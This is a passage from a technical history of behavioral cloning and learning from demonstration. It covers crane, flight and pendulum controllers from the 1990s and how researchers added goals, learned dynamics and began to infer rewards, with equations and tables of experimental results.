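Urbančič and Bratko (1995) reviewed work on pole balancing, flying, crane control and job scheduling in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* ("Behavioral cloning with machine-learning methods", in Slovene). In all four domains, researchers had used standard learning programs to produce clones that completed the task, and a clone had outperformed its demonstrator in some respect. In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko later added a fifth domain, electrical discharge machining, and drew much the same conclusion.

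This is a good argument that the traces contained usable skill, since the learning programs were general-purpose and had no equations for a crane or an aircraft. But it shows only that at least one clone worked in each domain. Urbančič and Bratko noted that success depended heavily on the learning program's settings. One important choice was the delay between state and action, which researchers had to find by systematically trying different values. Suc and Bratko put the share of controllers that worked at "typically well below 50%".

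Suppose the share is 30 percent and a researcher tries ten settings. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97 .$$

Clones built from the same traces are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but even an unreliable method can produce at least one working clone in every domain if people keep trying. Trying again is easy in a simulator, but on a real crane each failed clone could send a heavy load swinging out of control. Bratko therefore counted the lack of any guarantee of getting a working clone as a separate problem from the brittleness of the clones that worked.

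In the most encouraging test, Kerr and Kibira cloned a person who assigned workers to stations on a simulated production line in a telephone factory. According to Sammut's summary, the examples came from 200 shifts and the test covered 25 simulated shifts with random variations. The clone achieved significantly better throughput than a scheduler built with traditional optimization, and it did at least as well as the person.

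This clone coped with variation better than the aircraft and crane clones did, perhaps because its inputs included the number of telephones still needed to meet the shift's target, a measure of how far it was from its goal. A hand-written rule also triggered a new assignment whenever a machine broke down, a buffer overfilled or labor suddenly fell short. The traces presumably contained many such events, because dealing with them was the scheduler's job, whereas a pilot on a calm day has much less to correct.

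### Correcting in small steps

Camacho's response to the weakness of the F-16 autopilots was the *incremental-correction* model. An earlier clone of his would output a control setting, such as "elevator at 1.2". The new one outputs a change to the present setting:

$$\Delta u = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the situation is acceptable}\\ f(\text{state, goals, other controls}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

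One learned module determines whether to make a change, and a second determines how large it should be. After each change, the controller waits for the effect to show before reassessing the situation. Camacho and Brazdil argued that people also make a reasonable first guess, see what happens and adjust.

The advantage shows up when conditions change. Suppose an aircraft needs an elevator setting of $\bar u$ to hold its altitude in the traces, but $\bar u+\Delta$ when it carries a heavier load. Let $e$ be the altitude error. A clone that sets $u=\bar u+ke$ settles where $ke=\Delta$, so it stays off its target altitude by $\Delta/k$. An incremental controller with

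$$u_{t+1}=u_t+k\,e_t$$

keeps adding corrections until the error is gone (or, in Camacho's version, small enough to be acceptable). Its setting is the sum of past corrections, much like the accumulated-error term in Donaldson's model of a human operator. If the corrections are too large or come too quickly, the aircraft will overshoot, which is why the waiting matters.

To test the model, Camacho flew 90 level left turns in a simulated F-16. The program drew a new altitude, bank angle and final heading for each turn at random from a permitted range. He trained the clones on half of the flights and used the other half to measure how well they predicted his actions. The inputs included deviations from the target altitude, so one set of rules could work for different targets.

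The version built with C4.5 flew all 90 turns successfully. On the 45 that had not been used for training, the average deviations from the targets were:

| Controller | Altitude (feet) | Climb rate (feet per minute) | Bank angle (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camacho | 21 | 194 | 0.71 |
| Clone built with C4.5 | 34 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Clone built with CART | 14 | 104 | 0.4 |

CART, another tree-building program, can predict numbers and test several variables at once. Its clone was more accurate than the pilot on all three measures, while the C4.5 clone was worse on altitude.

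This is the best-documented success for direct copying on the F-16. However, the new turns had targets from the same range as the training turns, and "successful" meant only that the aircraft did not crash before the end. Camacho and Brazdil reported no test with turbulence, a damaged control or a target outside that range. All the flights came from one pilot, who had designed the model himself.

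### Which explanation fits

Researchers attributed the clones' brittleness to large trees, inconsistent demonstrators, states missing from the traces, and rules without a memory or a goal. The experiments provide some evidence for choosing among these explanations.

Size is the easiest to rule out as a general explanation. Camacho and Brazdil also built a clone with IndLog, a program that learns logical rules. Its rules were far smaller than the C4.5 trees, and they predicted the size of the pilot's corrections more accurately on the flights held back from training. (The aileron and elevator errors below are on different scales.)

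| Learner | Rules for the size of aileron changes | Aileron error | Elevator error | Result in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 663 nodes | 4.0 | 2.1 | Flew all 90 turns |
| CART | 75 nodes | 1.8 | 1.5 | Rated the most robust |
| IndLog | 5 clauses | 1.6 | 1.4 | Could not fly the 90 turns |

Camacho and Brazdil had expected the linear equations in the IndLog rules to make the controller more robust by extrapolating to deviations larger than any in the traces. But the extrapolated control movements were very large and made the aircraft unstable. C4.5 predicted the pilot's actions less accurately but avoided this problem because it can output only labels that appear in its training data.

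The table also shows the risk of selecting a clone by how well it predicts recorded actions. Camacho and Brazdil had tuned each component by its predictions on recorded flights, and acknowledged that this missed the interactions between controls in actual flight. They planned to include the simulator in the tuning. Sammut's team had already used the better test, pruning its trees until they could no longer fly.

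Inconsistent demonstrators make learning harder. Urbančič and Bratko wrote that every group in their review advised against mixing traces from different operators. One of the crane volunteers had a similar problem when she tried to combine her own way of working with someone else's instructions and became confused. But inconsistency doesn't explain why the trees did so badly on the fastest operator's traces. Suc and Bratko built successful controllers from that operator's traces by learning the intended path and the crane's dynamics separately, so the traces contained the necessary information and direct copying had failed to extract it. *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning* reports that this indirect approach usually worked better than mapping states straight to actions.

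Arentz's experiments with turbulence directly support the missing-states explanation, because the resulting rules coped better without being given any explicit goal. Sammut's second-hand account gives neither the number of flights nor a success rate, so it shows that training with turbulence helped, but not by how much. Bain and Sammut wrote that training with noise helps "to some extent", but that a clone can still fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its examples.

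Urbančič and Bratko considered poor coverage a likely cause of brittleness, but they thought it mattered more that clones had no representation of goals, subgoals or causes. Bratko later made the point more precisely. An operator's action depends on the state $s$, but also on the current goal $g$ and the recent history $h$, and neither of these is in the usual training example. A regression tree trained to minimize squared error approximates

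$$\hat\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi^*(s,g,h)\mid s\big],$$

the average of the operator's actions in that state over whatever goals and histories the traces happen to include. If an operator pushes left in pursuit of one subgoal and right in pursuit of another, the average may be a feeble push that serves neither.

Bratko's own pole-balancing experiment suggests that memory was less important for success than this argument implies. Eight students each had 150 trials at controlling a cart and pole through an instrument display, without being told what the system was. Two who had succeeded at least once then spent about a week trying to write their method as a program, but none of their programs completed the task. The two students complained that the program could use only the current values, whereas they had also paid attention to how long a value had been moving in one direction. Yet a standard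 one-line control rule does the task without memory, by taking the sign of a weighted sum of the four state variables.

One of the two, Andrej Zalar, later cloned himself. By then he knew what the system was and could watch an animation of it. He recorded two careful traces that started from opposite sides of the track, and used ten seconds of each. After heavy pruning to remove small inconsistencies, the learning program produced several successful clones that depended only on the current state. The one Bratko examined reversed its push about five times as often as Zalar did, and its motion looked more like the standard controller's than his.

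When Bratko added the previous push to the inputs and reduced every variable to positive, zero or negative, the resulting tree was closer to Zalar's style. One of its rules was to keep pushing left while the pole was rotating left. But the tree did not specify exactly when to switch direction, and pruning had removed the cart's position and velocity. It described how Zalar kept the pole swinging about the vertical, but not how he brought the cart to the middle of the track.

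Camacho's work indicates more directly how much goals help. Before the incremental-correction model, he tried a "Goals model", which gave the clone target values as inputs and let him combine traces from different flight plans. Camacho and Brazdil reported that this improved robustness but fell well short of what they wanted. The incremental model kept the goals and changed the form of the output, and the controllers became much more robust. Robustness therefore depended both on giving the clone a target and on how the clone used the difference between the target and the present state.

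The disagreement over causes arises partly because "robustness" is used for two abilities: recovering from a disturbance and pursuing a new target. Traces that include more varied states help a clone recover, but to pursue a new target it needs some way to represent the goal. Camacho's controllers could represent goals because he chose which variables counted as goals and gave the program their target values for every flight.

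## Adding goals to cloned controllers

Camacho chose the targets for his F-16 clones himself. Other cloning researchers also added goals in the 1990s, and some tried to have their programs find the targets in the traces. None of these programs inferred a reward function.

Bain and Sammut argued that a clone without goals has no flexible way to choose an action in a totally new situation. If an aircraft is too low and its throttle has jammed, a pilot can raise the nose instead, at least for a while, but the clone's rules don't connect either control to climbing.

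In *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, Michie put some of the blame on machine learning in general, arguing that researchers cared so much about program performance that they neglected to divide problems into goals and subgoals. One of his examples was Alen Shapiro's work on a chess endgame. A program that learned directly from basic features of the board produced a tree of 83 nodes, which Michie called a theory for Martians. Shapiro then had a chess master name eight intermediate concepts, and the program learned a small tree for each, which gave a result people could read.

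Flying divides naturally into deciding what the aircraft should be doing at the moment and choosing the control that will make it do that.

### Asking an expert what each control does

Stirling's CHURPS (Compressed Heuristic Universal Reaction Planners), the subject of a 1995 doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, starts by questioning the expert. For every control and every variable that matters, the expert gives a number from 0 to 1 for how directly the control affects the variable. Bain and Sammut illustrate this *influence matrix* with five controls and three variables:

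| Control | Influence on X | Influence on Y | Influence on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A planning program uses the matrix to choose a control for each variable:

1. List the variables that are away from their desired values, with the most important first.
2. Take the first variable on the list. If only one control affects it, use that one. Otherwise, use the most influential control for a large deviation and a weaker one for a small deviation. Among the weaker controls, prefer the one that disturbs the other variables least.
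3. Add any variables that the chosen control will disturb to the list.
4. Repeat until the list is empty.

Suppose the operator wants to double Y and keep X and Z unchanged. The deviation in Y is large, so the planner assigns C, the control with the most influence on Y. C also changes Z slightly, so the planner adds Z to the list of variables to correct. For this small deviation it considers the weaker controls, A and B, and chooses B because A would disturb X. B also affects Y, but C is already assigned to correct Y. A novice might carry out this plan one control at a time, while an expert would move both controls at once.

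Skilled operators don't stop to work through such a list, so Stirling ran the planner in advance. It made a plan for every combination of deviations (zero, small or large) and broken controls. With three variables and five controls, that is $3^3\times2^5=864$ cases. C4.5, the tree-building program from the Cessna experiment, then compressed the plans into decision trees. The tree for X selects A if A is working, D if A has failed, and F if both have failed. A conventional controller then moves the chosen control in proportion to the remaining error.

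CHURPS therefore has the flexibility that Bain and Sammut found missing from clones, and it can handle failures that no demonstrator has experienced. But it isn't behavioral cloning, because it relies on what people can say about a skill and doesn't need a recording of it. C4.5's examples came from the planner, and the planner's knowledge came from the expert's matrix.

The expert also had to state the goals in more detail. The pilots in the Cessna experiment were told only to turn left until the heading was between 140° and 180°. For CHURPS, the expert specified the same turn as a roll of 25° ± 2°, a pitch of 3° ± 5°, an airspeed of 100 ± 40 knots, and a climb rate of 1 ± 5 feet per second. At the end of the turn, the roll had to return to zero while the other targets stayed the same.

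Stirling's method controlled both a simulated steel-rolling mill and the simulated aircraft. Bain and Sammut wrote that it had so far produced smoother and more robust controllers than cloning, though they gave no figures. They wanted to know how much of the expert's contribution a program could learn from traces.

### GRAIL learns effects and targets separately

GRAIL (Goal-directed Reactive Abduction from Inductive Learning) was published in 1999. It replaces the usual rules, which predict the pilot's action from the state, with two other kinds. *Effects rules* predict how the aircraft responds to an action. *Goals rules* give the value that the pilot aims for in each situation. C4.5 can learn both from the pilot's trace.

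Bain and Sammut printed the effects rules for the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose:

| Elevator setting | Rate at which the nose rises |
|---|---|
| −0.28 (pull back) | 3 |
| −0.19 (pull back gently) | 1 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 (push forward) | −1 |

They also printed the goal rules for the nose angle during take-off. The target is 0 for the first part of the run along the runway, then 20, then 40. Above about 68 feet it is 100. It drops to 40 above 1,919 feet and to 20 above 1,999 feet, as the aircraft levels out. The simulator's log recorded angles in tenths of a degree, so 100 is presumably 10°, close to the 11° at which the pilots in the 1992 experiment climbed. GRAIL's rules include the climbing angle as a number that people can read and change, unlike the elevator tree from the 1992 experiment, which had a threshold of 4° and from which the climbing angle could not be read.

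About five times a second, the controller compares the target with the present state and looks for the action whose learned effect comes closest to what it needs. Take an aircraft at 1,000 feet with its nose at 7°, which is 70 in the log's units:

1. The goals rules give a target of 100.
2. The controller subtracts the present angle from the target, $100-70=30$, and treats the difference as the rate it wants.
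3. No rule produces a rate of 30. The nearest available rate is 3, so the controller sets the elevator to −0.28.
4. A fifth of a second later, it starts again with the new angle.

In symbols, if setting $a_i$ produces the rate $v_i$ and the controller wants the rate $v^*$, it chooses

$$a = a_k, \qquad k=\arg\min_i |v^*-v_i| .$$

If two rules are equally close, the controller uses the one that covers more training examples. When the nose reaches 99, the wanted rate is 1 and the controller eases the elevator to −0.19. At 100 it centers the elevator. If the nose overshoots to 104, the wanted rate is −4, the nearest rate is −1, and the controller pushes forward.

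Someone who wanted a shallower climb could change the 100 to 60 and leave the elevator rules alone. If the aircraft had a more powerful elevator, the program could relearn the effects and keep the targets. With the 1992 trees, either change would have required new flights or a search through the thresholds.

According to the elevator rules, pushing forward by 0.9 lowers the nose only a third as fast as pulling back by 0.28 raises it. A real elevator is unlikely to be so lopsided. The rules came from a single trace, and perhaps this pilot pushed forward that hard only when something else was lifting the nose. An effects rule records what followed an action in the trace, which may differ from what the action does in general. The controller partly compensates for this by checking frequently and pushing until the nose comes down.

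The goal rules have a similar weakness. They predict the nose angle from the height and the distance along the runway, so the "goal" is the angle this pilot usually held at that point. If the pilot meant to climb at 10° but regularly drifted up to 11°, the program would set the target at 11°. Bain and Sammut acknowledged that height and distance leave out much of what a pilot uses to set goals, and called this part of the work preliminary.

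GRAIL treated the throttle differently. One possible goal in its rules is "throttle = 100", which the controller achieves by setting the throttle to 100, so this is still copying an action. The throttle's effect on airspeed was harder to learn because it depends on the nose angle and takes longer to appear, and Bain and Sammut were still working on it.

### Smaller theories, but no landing yet

Bain and Sammut compared GRAIL with the 1992 method on the two stages at either end of the flight:

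| Stage | Method | Flights | Examples | Lines of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 1992 | 30 | 1,804 | 221 |
| Take-off | GRAIL | 1 | 1,014 | 65 |
| Landing | 1992 | 30 | 8,428 | 8,542 |
| Landing | GRAIL | 5 | 3,072 | 680 |

GRAIL got so many examples from so few flights because it sampled them about every 0.2 seconds. The 1992 simulator had recorded the state only when the pilot changed a control. Those records were no use for learning effects, which also requires data on what happens while the pilot does nothing.

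The rules for landing shrank by a factor of more than 12, from 8,542 lines to 680, but separating goals from effects may not explain all of the reduction. The older method learned from thirty flights and GRAIL from five. More flights contain more inconsistencies, and a tree-building program adds branches to deal with them. Bain and Sammut did not report how large the older method's rules would have been with the same five flights. The older rules also landed the aircraft, while GRAIL's had so far produced only a reasonable approach to the runway.

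They wrote that they had some reason to expect GRAIL to cope better with new starting conditions, but that this still "needs to be substantiated". The comparison therefore supports the claim that goals make a clone shorter and easier to read, but it provides no evidence about robustness, which was the main reason for adding goals.

### Letting the pilot correct the autopilot

Shiraz and Sammut left more of the goals to the human trainer. They reasoned that an operator who knows the goals can tell when a program is failing and discuss why. Their system, Parvaz, began with an autopilot that did nothing. When the autopilot went wrong, the trainer paused the flight and compared the current instrument readings with those from the case that had prompted the active rule. The trainer picked out the differences that mattered, and the system built an exception from them. The log also had two new entries,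 which recorded how far the actual heading and nose angle were from the desired ones.

The trainer's first correction on the runway was to open the throttle. The aircraft then rolled along the ground without taking off, so the trainer added rules for the flaps and the stick, and continued in this way through the flight. Some parts, especially the landing, were too hard to put into words. For these, the trainer could fly the aircraft, and a learning program would add a rule wherever the trainer's action differed from what the existing rules would have done. Bain and Sammut report that all of Shiraz's subjects, including novices who had never used a flight simulator, built working controllers by combining these methods.

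Parvaz did not infer anyone's goals. Its advantage was that the trainer responded to situations that the autopilot's own flying had created. A careful pilot's log lacks such situations, which DAgger later collected systematically.

### Subgoals for a crane

In Ljubljana, Suc and Bratko (1997), in *Skill Reconstruction as Induction of LQ Controllers with Subgoals*, brought in a standard tool of control theory. LQ stands for linear-quadratic. The dynamics are linear, and the cost is quadratic:

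$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t, \qquad J=\sum_t\Big[(x_t-g)^\top Q\,(x_t-g)+u_t^\top R\,u_t\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the control and $g$ is the target. The matrix $Q$ sets the penalty for being away from each part of the target, and $R$ sets the penalty for using the controls. If the system can rest at $g$ without any control, the lowest-cost action is

$$u_t=-K(x_t-g),$$

where $K$ is a matrix that an engineer can compute from $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$.

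According to Camacho and Brazdil, the program induced an approximate model of the system from the traces, and this model made it possible to identify the subgoals the operator supposedly pursued at various stages. In the notation above, the program learned $A$ and $B$ and a series of targets $g$.

An LQ controller has a reward function, $-J$, but LQ theory takes $Q$ and $R$ as given, and finding the targets does not determine them. For example, suppose a load moves exactly as far as the operator tells it to, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t$. With $Q=1$ and $R=1$, the best controller covers 62 percent of the remaining distance at every step. With $R=10$, it covers 27 percent. Both controllers bring the load to the same $g$, so knowing only $g$ is not enough to decide which one to build.

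In later work on the crane, Suc and Bratko replaced the series of subgoals with a continuous one. Suc and Bratko had a program look for equations relating the variables in the operator's trace. From one of the fastest operator's runs it found this equation for the trolley's speed at the next step:

$$\dot X_{\text{des}} = 0.902+0.090X-0.0018X^2+0.050\,\Phi ,$$

where $X$ is the trolley's position in meters and $\Phi$ is the angle of the rope. If the load hangs straight down, the desired speed is 0.9 meters per second at the start and about 2 near the 25-meter mark, and it falls to roughly zero at the target, 60 meters away. The last term controls the swing by speeding the trolley up as the rope angle increases and slowing it down as the angle decreases.

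The equation gives a desired speed for any combination of position and angle, including combinations the operator never encountered, and does not depend on time. If a gust pushes the load out of line, the controller still has a target speed, though that target may be a poor one far from the original path.

Another program learned the crane's dynamics. It stored the states and actions it had observed and, whenever the controller needed a prediction, fitted a linear model to the stored points nearest the present state. The controller then chose the pair of forces that would bring the crane closest to the desired speed and rope length. Šuc and colleagues call this an *indirect controller*:

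$$a_t=\arg\min_a\ \operatorname{diff}\big(\hat f(s_t,a),\ \hat g(s_t)\big),$$

where $\hat f$ is the learned model of the dynamics, $\hat g$ is the learned path, and diff measures the distance between the predicted state and the desired one. An ordinary clone copies the operator's actions. An indirect controller copies the results of those actions and works out for itself how to obtain them.

The resulting crane controller finished faster than the run it had learned from. Learning from faster runs also usually produced better paths, whereas regression trees had learned best from slow, cautious runs.

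### Why learn the path and the dynamics separately?

Suc and Bratko argued for the separation in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning* (2000). They proposed their analysis of the learner's errors as a plausible explanation of why the separation usually works better. A one-variable case shows how the two kinds of controller can respond to errors.

An operator might move a load at position $x$ to the 60-meter mark by setting the action $u=0.5(60-x)$. A direct clone has to learn this as a single formula, $u=30-0.5x$. If it learns 29 instead of 30, an error of 3 percent, the load comes to rest where $29-0.5x=0$, at 58 meters, two meters short of the goal.

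An indirect controller learns the target $g$ and, separately, how strongly the control acts. Let the true strength be $b$, so that $x_{t+1}=x_t+bu_t$, and let the learned strength be $\hat b$. The controller sets $u_t=(g-x_t)/\hat b$, and the distance from the target becomes

$$g-x_{t+1}=\Big(1-\frac{b}{\hat b}\Big)(g-x_t).$$

If the program's model doubles the control's true strength, the distance halves at every step. If the model underestimates the strength by a third, the load overshoots, but the distance still halves. The controller fails only if the model gets the control's direction wrong or puts its strength at less than half the true value, although a constant push that the model leaves out, such as a steady wind, would still hold the load away from the target. This fits the report by Šuc and colleagues that errors in the dynamics generally did little harm as long as the model was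 qualitatively correct.

However, nothing corrects errors in the learned path. The crane program's equation for the rope length ended at 30.7 meters when the task required 32. Suc and Bratko fixed this by adding 1.3 to the equation, which they could do only because they already knew where the load was supposed to go.

### Flying through windows in the sky

Šuc, Bratko and Sammut tried the indirect method on a simulated Pilatus PC-9, a two-seat training aircraft. Three pilots flew a left-hand circuit from take-off to landing. The display had few landmarks, so the researchers placed eight square windows, each 200 feet wide, in the sky for the pilots to fly through. The learning program received the horizontal and vertical direction of the next window relative to the aircraft.

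The program looked only for *qualitative* rules, which specify whether one quantity rises or falls with another but not by how much. From some of the traces, it learned that the aircraft should bank toward the window, more steeply the further it lies to the side, and that the nose should go up or down in the same way. The researchers then showed that a very simple numerical version was enough:

$$\text{roll}=-1.8\,a_g, \qquad \text{pitch}=-1.0\,e_g+0.02\,(\text{flaps}-20),$$

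where $a_g$ and $e_g$ are the angles to the window, sideways and vertically. (The minus signs are there because the simulator measured the two kinds of angle in opposite directions.) A linear model of the aircraft, which the program had fitted to three flights, converted the desired roll into a movement of the stick. Its equation for the roll $r$ one second later was

$$r_{t+1}=0.994\,r_t-0.003\,v_t+2.773\,s_t+0.155,$$

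with $v$ for the airspeed and $s$ for the sideways position of the stick. If the window is one degree to the left, the wings are level and the airspeed is 100, the desired roll is −1.8° and the equation gives a stick position of about −0.6.

To find out how much the exact numbers matter, the researchers generated 50 random controllers that obeyed the qualitative rules and some simple facts about flying. Twenty-seven of them (54 percent) completed the circuit at least partially, meaning that they landed successfully, flew through at least five of the windows and missed any others by less than 100 feet. That rate is not obviously far above the "well below 50%" that Suc and Bratko gave for ordinary clones, but these controllers used random numbers instead of fitted ones.

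The results under changed conditions are more impressive. The researchers took ten controllers that had flown the original circuit perfectly and added turbulence, which was absent from the training flights. All ten completed at least part of the circuit. Eight also completed at least part of a new flight plan that included a climbing right turn and a sharper left turn than any in the traces. Combining the turbulence with the new plan gave similar results. The researchers did not run the same tests on direct clones, so the size of the improvement over copying is unknown.

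The controllers could fly a right turn that was not in their training data because the rule used the window's direction rather than a place on the map. The program learned how to fly toward windows that people supplied, and people also chose roll, pitch, airspeed and flaps as the variables with targets. The airspeed target was less flexible because it depended on the aircraft's position relative to the runway, which tied it to the original circuit.

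In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly*, Isaac and Sammut (2003) stayed closer to ordinary cloning. Their system learned the goal settings for the parts of a flight, then learned control rules for achieving them. Šuc and colleagues point out that these rules still come directly from the pilot's behavior, whereas an indirect controller uses a model to search for the action. Isaac and Sammut used model trees, which have a formula instead of a fixed label at the end of each branch, and found them compact and easy to understand.

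Their clones flew maneuvers in turbulence in a realistic simulator and could reuse what they had learned on a flight path that included new maneuvers. Performance improved when the researchers allowed for the pilot's reaction time and for "goal anticipation". A pilot who starts to level the wings shortly before reaching a new heading is already pursuing the next goal, so a program that pairs those actions with the current goal will learn from mismatched examples.

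### What a target value leaves out

These systems learned or received a target for each of several variables, such as a nose angle of 10° and an airspeed of 100 knots. A reward function can include the same targets, but it also has to score every state in which the aircraft misses them. One simple form is

$$R=-w_\theta(\theta-10)^2-w_v(v-100)^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the nose angle, $v$ is the airspeed, and $w_\theta$ and $w_v$ set how much each miss matters. Any positive weights give the same two targets, so knowing the targets leaves the trade-off between them completely open.

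That makes no difference to where the aircraft ends up if it can reach both targets. But suppose it is too heavily loaded to reach both, even at full throttle, and can either hold its nose at 10° and fly at 70 knots or lower its nose to 6° and fly at 90. The reward is $-900w_v$ for the steeper climb and $-16w_\theta-100w_v$ for the shallower one, so the shallower climb is better whenever $w_\theta$ is less than 50 times $w_v$. A pilot who worries about stalling would lower the nose. GRAIL's elevator rules depend only on the nose angle, so they would hold it at 10° while the speed fell, although the trace contained no evidence that the pilot would have accepted this.

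CHURPS came closest to representing trade-offs. The expert could rank the variables by importance, and the tolerances in the left turn were 2° for roll but 40 knots for airspeed. These settings determine which errors the controller deals with first and which it ignores, but not how many knots of airspeed error to accept for one degree less roll error when both are outside their limits. An indirect controller also needs weights, because it has to combine several errors into one measure of distance from the desired state, and finding the operator's path doesn't provide those weights.

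The flight controllers mostly did not need weights because each target had its own control. Moving the stick sideways changed the roll, moving it forward or back changed the pitch, and the throttle changed the airspeed. Under normal conditions, a controller could meet all three targets without trading one off against another.

The operator could reduce the load's swing only by changing the trolley's speed, which also affected how long the job took. In Suc and Bratko's equation, the coefficient 0.050 sets how much the trolley's speed responds to the rope's angle, so it reflects how the operator balanced reducing the swing against finishing sooner. But the coefficient also depends on the crane. A load on a longer rope swings more slowly, and the same operator, with the same preferences, would probably respond to the angle differently. To work out the new coefficient, a program would need to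 know how much delay the operator would accept to avoid a given amount of swing, which is the kind of information reward inference tries to recover.

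## A robot arm that used a demonstration to set its reward

In 1997, a year before Russell's proposal, Christopher Atkeson and Stefan Schaal built a robot that used a demonstration to set its own reward. At a robotics conference that April, they described learning "an optimization criterion" from the demonstration and a model of the task from repeated attempts (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997). In July, *Robot learning from demonstration* (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997) called the criterion a reward function. The reward mostly measured how closely the robot followed the person's path, although the description sounds very close to reward inference.

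### Replaying the person's swing

The task is to move a hand-held hinge so that the pendulum hanging from it swings up, and then to keep the pendulum balanced upright. Atkeson wrote in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the task suited the experiment because people need practice to learn it and anyone can see whether an attempt has worked. The robot was a seven-joint hydraulic arm at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto. Two cameras recorded the person's demonstration and later the robot's own attempts.

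The person swung the pendulum up by moving their hand horizontally. On its first attempt, the robot followed the recorded hand path. The pendulum didn't get even halfway up and then swung back and forth around the hanging position.

Atkeson blamed differences between the person's and the robot's task dynamics. The arm's inaccuracy may also have contributed. Schaal (1997) reported in *Learning From Demonstration* that the arm did not carry out commands very accurately, and Miyamoto and Kawato (1998) noted in *A tennis serve and upswing learning robot based on bi-directional theory* that even a minimal change in the control input can greatly change how a pendulum behaves.

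Replaying a movement is cruder than behavioral cloning. A replay depends only on the time since the start, so the hand would have moved the same way even if the pendulum had fallen off. The failed first attempt is therefore evidence against replay but not against cloning in general. A clone could have reacted to the pendulum's angle, but Atkeson did not report trying one. A single demonstration of about two seconds, sampled 60 times a second, would have given a clone only about 120 examples, all along one path.

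### A reward built around the path

For the next attempts, the robot planned its own hand movement. The planner minimized a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

$$C(x_k,u_k)=(x_k-x_k^d)^\top(x_k-x_k^d)+u_k^\top u_k .$$

The index $k$ is the sample number. The state $x_k$ consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity and the hand's position and velocity, $x_k^d$ is the state at the same moment in the person's demonstration, and $u_k$ is the hand's acceleration. The first term penalizes departures from the demonstrated path, and the second penalizes effort.

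This is the cost from Suc and Bratko's LQ controllers, with every weight set to 1 and a target that moves along the demonstrated path. Atkeson took the target from the demonstration but chose the weights himself.

With angles in radians and distances in meters, equal weights can rank outcomes strangely. Suppose one plan ends with the pendulum upright and at rest but the hand 40 centimeters from where the person's hand was. Another ends with the hand in the right place and the pendulum at rest but tilted by 0.3 radians, or 17°. The penalty at that moment is 0.16 for the first plan and 0.09 for the second, so the tilted pendulum scores better, although someone trying to balance a pendulum would surely choose the upright one.

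### Planning with an unreliable model

The robot also needed a model of how the pendulum responds to the hand. As in Suc and Bratko's crane controller, a program fitted this model locally to stored data, here from the robot's own attempts. Atkeson did not give the program an equation of motion. Tests on the stored data soon showed that the hand's position and velocity contributed almost nothing to predictions of the pendulum's velocity. The physics agrees. If $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $l$ is the pendulum's length, the equation that Schaal gave for the same kind of task rearranges to

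$$\ddot\theta=\frac{g\sin\theta-u\cos\theta}{l},$$

which contains the hand's acceleration $u$ but not its position or velocity.

Atkeson first tried a standard planner, which repeatedly simulates a plan with the model and improves it. The planner "did not work at all" with these learned models. It needed a starting plan that obeyed the model, which was hard to find, and running an inaccurate model forward often produced wild predictions. It also relied on the model's derivatives, which were even less accurate than its predictions.

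The trouble arose because planners amplify a model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that an odd movement will swing the pendulum up with little effort, a planner searching for the highest reward will tend to choose that movement.

Atkeson's solution was to let the planner disagree with the model at a price. It treated the states and the actions as separate unknowns and minimized

$$\sum_k\Big[C(x_k,u_k)+\lambda\,\big|x_{k+1}-f(x_k,u_k)\big|^2\Big],$$

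where $f$ is the learned model and $\lambda$ sets the price. Values of $\lambda$ from 100 to 100,000 worked about equally well. If $\lambda$ was too high, planning failed because the planner had to follow the model's errors. Learning also failed with $\lambda=0$, because the model no longer affected the plan. The formula shows why: the cheapest plan then has the pendulum following the demonstration perfectly while the hand never accelerates, at a total cost of zero.

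The whole procedure was:

1. Follow the person's hand path and record what happens.
2. Build a model from the recorded data.
3. Starting from the demonstration, search for the plan with the lowest cost.
4. Carry out the plan, add the new data and return to step 2.

The first planned attempt got the pendulum a little higher than the replay had, and the second swung it all the way up. Counting the replay, the robot succeeded on its third trial. Atkeson called this behavior quite repeatable but gave no success rate. The robot learned separately to balance the pendulum at the top, and kept it upright for several minutes until the trial ended automatically.

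Keeping the plan near the demonstrated path may also have limited the effect of the model's errors, because it steered the plan away from states for which the robot had no data. Atkeson did not test this by planning with a reward only for an upright pendulum.

### Correcting the outcome without a model

Planning was not always enough, and Atkeson and Schaal found it useful to add a component that corrected the robot's performance directly, without a model. It compensated for models that took too long to learn and for *structural* errors, which arise when the chosen form of a model cannot represent the real machine, however much data is available. Locally fitted models avoid assuming a particular equation but need plenty of data. Atkeson calculated that a full model of the arm's response to commands would need 21 inputs, far too many for a robot to learn it from a few trials.

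Miyamoto and Kawato's work at ATR shows how correction without a dynamics model can operate. Their program reduced a demonstration to a few *via-points*, which are positions that the movement has to pass through, and joined them with a smooth path. It then changed some of the via-points after each attempt:

$$S^{n+1}=S^n+J^{\#}B\,(T^{d}-T^n).$$

$S^n$ holds the via-points used on attempt $n$, and $T^n$ is the result, while $T^d$ is the desired result. The matrix $J$ records how the result changes when a via-point moves, $J^{\#}$ is its generalized inverse, and $B$ limits the size of each correction.

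They taught the same type of arm a simple tennis serve, in which it tossed a ball from a cup attached to the racket and then hit it into a goal about two meters away. To estimate $J$ for the toss, they moved the via-points a centimeter at a time and observed where the ball went. The arm missed the ball on its first attempt, hit it with the center of the racket on the 25th, and could put it in the goal by the 60th. These counts include the trials used to estimate $J$.

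The pendulum was harder because $J$ changed greatly as the movement improved, so corrections based on the first attempt became wrong. In simulation, Miyamoto and Kawato had their program re-estimate $J$ as it learned. Their method needed neither a reward function nor a model of the dynamics, but the researchers had to choose which result to measure and its target value.

### Which part of a demonstration helps?

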